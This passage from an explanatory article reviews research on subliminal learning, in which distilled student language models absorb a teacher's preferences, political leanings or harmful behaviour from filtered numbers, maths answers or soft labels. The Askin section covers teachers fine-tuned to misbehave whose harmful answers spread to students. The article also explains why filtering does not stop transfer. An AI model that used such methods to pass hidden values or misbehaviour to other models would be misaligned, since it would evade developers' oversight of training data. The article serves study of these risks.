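*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tested the second channel with pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teacher models that had learned opposite opinions. In one pair, the teachers scored 0.72 and 0.26 for agreement with Democrats. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: common-sense puzzles with numbered options (WinoGrande), exam questions with lettered options (MMLU) and school maths problems with written-out working (GSM8K). None of the questions asked for an opinion about the survey topics.

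The researchers then trained three small base models on the answers. They measured the gap between students of opposite teachers, which cancels any effect of the prompts or the fine-tuning that both students share. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Survey questions covered in the teachers' training | Other survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
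| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The students acquired between 2% and 13% of their teachers' gap. The OLMo students acquired at least as much as the Llama students, so the transfer didn't require the teacher and student to come from the same developer. The average gap was also positive for each of the three task sets.

Each student figure averages 45 pairs (three demographic comparisons, five ways of training the teachers and three task sets). If a student's score varies by 5 points between runs, which is within the range the researchers found for post-training in general, the standard error of each figure is about 5 × √(2/45) = 1.1 points. The Llama and OLMo gaps would then be more than three standard errors from zero, but the Qwen gaps could be due to chance.

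It is less clear that the students learned opinions. The teachers had partly learned which option number to choose, and on the common-sense puzzles, opposite teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". The students were not simply copying the numbers, because transfer also occurred through lettered and written-out answers. But they could still have picked up a general leaning towards high or low options. Testing both option orders would reveal this.

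The teachers were also poor at some of the tasks. The Qwen model's maths accuracy fell from 68.9% to 29.6% after training because its teachers averaged only 40.9%. A developer would normally choose a better teacher and discard wrong answers, which might remove some of the signal.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) did discard wrong answers in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They told a teacher in its system prompt to like a particular animal, had it solve the same kind of maths problem, and removed solutions that mentioned the animal. Averaged over five models, students that started from the same model as their teacher became 3.3 percentage points more likely to name that animal, while students of a neutral teacher became 0.2 points less likely. Most of the average increase came from Gemma 3 4B, which rose by 13.3 points, while the other four rose by about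 1 point or less. Training on correct answers can therefore pass on a preference, but how strongly it does so depends heavily on the model.

### Why the same starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning using lists of numbers. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue number sequences, and filtered the results to remove any reference to owls. When they fine-tuned another copy of the same model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurred when the training data was code or written-out reasoning, but not when the two models had independent starting weights.

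Their proof shows why shared starting weights help. Here is a simplified version. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. Its outputs on any prompt then change by JΔ_T, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student with the same starting weights takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate η, its weights change by

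Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's change was a small training step that made "owl" more likely, the student's step will usually make "owl" more likely too.

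A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Raising either weight by 1 raises the model's score for the number 7 by 1, and raising a also raises its score for "owl" by 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a by 1, which also raises its score for 7. A student with the same starting weights matches the new score for 7 by raising a and b by 0.5 each, so its owl score rises by 0.5. In a student from another training run, raising a might lower the score for 7 instead. That student would match the teacher by lowering a and raising b, so its owl score would fall.

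As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, the proof applies only near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) checked the later steps in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. They trained a teacher using only the digit outputs, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

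The student had never trained on images of digits, but it classified 55% of them correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. This is possible because the spare outputs and the digit outputs share the same internal layers, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains for a similar network.

On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that would improve digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was less than 0.01, but that was enough for the student to learn to recognize digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component in that direction from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still learned to match the spare outputs.

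### How numbers can carry a preference for cats

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same process in language models. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The team calculated the teacher's vector by taking the teacher's average activations under a system prompt such as "You love cats" and subtracting its average activations under a neutral prompt.

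Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. A student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed little of this shift. Blank and colleagues then intervened at both ends:

- When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student.
- When they added the vector to a model with no special prompt, its numbers passed on the preference.
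- When they reversed the shift in a trained student, more than half of its preference disappeared.

According to this account, the vector makes the teacher talk about cats, which a filter can catch, and also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student learns to reproduce those numbers by acquiring the vector, which makes the student talk about cats too.

Another model may represent cats differently, so the same numbers may not give it the same preference. In one test, Blank and colleagues added Olmo 3's own trait vectors to Olmo 3 and had it predict numbers written by a Qwen model with the same traits. The vectors made its predictions worse. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector doesn't explain the whole effect, even for animal preferences. A ranking of hundreds of outcomes may be harder to reduce to one vector.

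### Transfer between unrelated models

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) argued that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), found that it does not. They used base models from the Pythia, PolyPythias and DataDecide suites, which let them vary the starting weights, the order of the pretraining text and the text itself.

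Each teacher was a model fine-tuned on 50 sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", all completed with the same animal. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers, and students trained on 10,000 of these continuations. Control students trained on numbers from the same model without the animal fine-tuning. Each student's score was the probability it gave to the animal when completing 50 new openings.

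For most pairs of models, Tang and colleagues tried about ten teachers with 30 or more student settings each. Many combinations had little effect, so the team counted exceedances, which are students that score higher than every control student for the same pair of models and the same animal. For example, if the highest control gives "dog" a probability of 2%, a student at 2.1% is an exceedance.

To estimate how many exceedances chance would produce, they shuffled the control labels among the runs 20,000 times. The chance limit in the table is the number of exceedances that only 5% of shuffles surpassed. The last two columns give the increase over the matched control, in percentage points, for exceedances only.

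| Teacher and student | Students that were exceedances | Number | Chance limit | Median increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia 160M** | | | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 5,806 | 258 | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 5,730 | 383 | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 957 | 264 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 5,010 | 586 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
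| **OLMo 1B** | | | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 907 | 62 | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 785 | 101 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 501 | 61 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 767 | 101 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | | | |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1,703 | 401 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B | 14% | 774 | 229 | 2.5 | 18.9 |

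Every count is far above the chance limit, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. But transfer between unrelated models was much weaker. In Pythia, the median increase fell from 35.3 points to 0.8 when both the starting weights and the data order differed, and the 0.8 figure covers only the 19% of students that were exceedances. Sharing starting weights increased transfer in Pythia but made no detectable difference between OLMo models trained on different text.

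The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. A developer would probably stop training earlier, but some transfer was already detectable by then.

In Pythia, part of the transfer came from which numbers the teacher produced most often. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random, based on how often the teacher began a list with each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of a Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger post-trained models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so results from Pythia may not carry over to commercial assistants.

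The researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they updated all of a model's weights or used plain gradient descent, but Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia 160M when they did both.

A transfer can fail because of either the teacher or the student. In soft-label tests on Pythia pretraining checkpoints, teachers from step 2,000 passed a preference to much later students, but later teachers passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000. Investigators should therefore test each pair in both directions before concluding that a value can't pass between them.

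Researchers should also check that their models differ as documented. Tang and colleagues found that some PolyPythias models released as having different starting weights had the same ones, so they had to train replacements.

### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

Tang and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with soft labels. They fine-tuned teachers on about 8,000 model-written documents that mentioned in passing how much people love a certain animal, such as bears. They fine-tuned placebo teachers on similar documents with no animals. Each student then wrote continuations of ordinary text, and a filter removed passages that mentioned the animal. On the remaining text, the student learned to match its teacher's probabilities for every next token.

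Among Pythia models of the same size, every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did. Students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. The preference for bears also passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models.

This is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the student is trained on the teacher's raised probability for "bear" even if the word never appears in the text. To test this, Tang and colleagues limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed 43 animal names from the calculation. Transfer dropped sharply between copies of Pythia 160M, and almost none remained from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M. Deleting mentions of a value from the training text therefore does little to prevent its transfer when the student learns from probabilities.

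The teacher's score only partly predicted how much of its preference it would pass on. First-person documents ("I've always found bears deeply endearing") gave teachers the strongest preference but led to the least transfer. Two teachers with the same value profile could therefore affect their students differently.

### Separating the teacher from the prompts

In hard-label distillation, the teacher influences the student only through the text it writes. With soft labels, one model can write the responses while another supplies the probabilities. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* to separate the influence of the text from that of the probabilities.

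The teachers were copies of Qwen3 14B fine-tuned to give harmful answers in one narrow area, either medical tutoring or sports summaries. Each teacher also wrote responses to the same prompts. The students started as copies of the original, well-behaved model. The table shows how often they gave harmful but coherent answers, averaged over four kinds of request.

| | Responses from the medical model | Responses from the sports model |
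|---|---|---|
| Medical model as teacher | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports model as teacher | 12.8% | 16.4% |

On average, changing the teacher changed the rate by 38 points, while changing who wrote the responses changed it by about 1 point.

The prompts affected how much of the teacher's behaviour the student learned. The original Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time. After learning from harmful teachers, it gave them 71.5% of the time when the training prompts were varied and everyday, and about 30% when they were maths problems. The rate was still 21.8% when the text was the maths dataset's own solutions and the teacher supplied only probabilities.

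The comparison with 6.7% lacks one control, a student that learned from a well-behaved teacher on the same maths problems. Without it, some of the rise could come from the maths training itself. But in Askin and colleagues' other runs, well-behaved teachers brought harmful students back to nearly the original rate, so fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

For hard labels, an investigator can add students trained on answers that people wrote, the same control suggested for WildChat. Here is the earlier example with that group added, using the same prompts, number of examples and training settings throughout:

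| Student | Chooses lower poverty |
|---|---|
| Before training | 60% |
| Trained on people's answers | 66% |
| Trained on the control teacher's answers | 75% |
| Trained on the answers of the teacher with the added value | 80% |

The prompts, the human answers and the fine-tuning together account for 6 points, learning from a model instead of people accounts for 9, and the added value accounts for 5. The 9 points matter most for explaining why released models agree, because a control teacher is an ordinary model with its own values. Comparing the two teachers' students cancels those values out. Using control teachers from several companies would show whether the 9 points depend on which teacher is used.

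### From animal preferences to commercial models

These experiments show that distillation can pass on preferences that nobody can see in the training text. They are much weaker evidence that distillation explains why rival companies' models share values.

Most of the detailed results come from a model with 160 million parameters and measure the probability of a single word, not a whole value profile. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tests political opinions, which are closer to values, in larger models, but the students' gaps were only 1 to 6 points.

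A company that distils a rival's model usually works under the conditions least favourable to subliminal transfer, because it has only the model's text and its student has different starting weights. The student would probably pick up more of the rival's values from answers that state them. The DeepSeek R1 responses in Olmo 3 Think's SFT data may include such answers. Subliminal transfer is more plausible within a company, where models may share starting weights and developers can use the teacher's full output probabilities.

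Later training could also remove what a student picked up. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on good answers of almost any kind stopped their models' harmful behaviour. But commercial distillation can use millions of examples instead of 10,000, and nobody knows how small effects add up at that scale.

Two students influenced by the same teacher may still not agree with each other. To test whether sharing a teacher makes models more alike, an investigator could train students from two lineages on one teacher's answers, and train other copies of the same students on answers from different teachers. If it does, the students' value profiles should be more similar when they share a teacher than when they don't.
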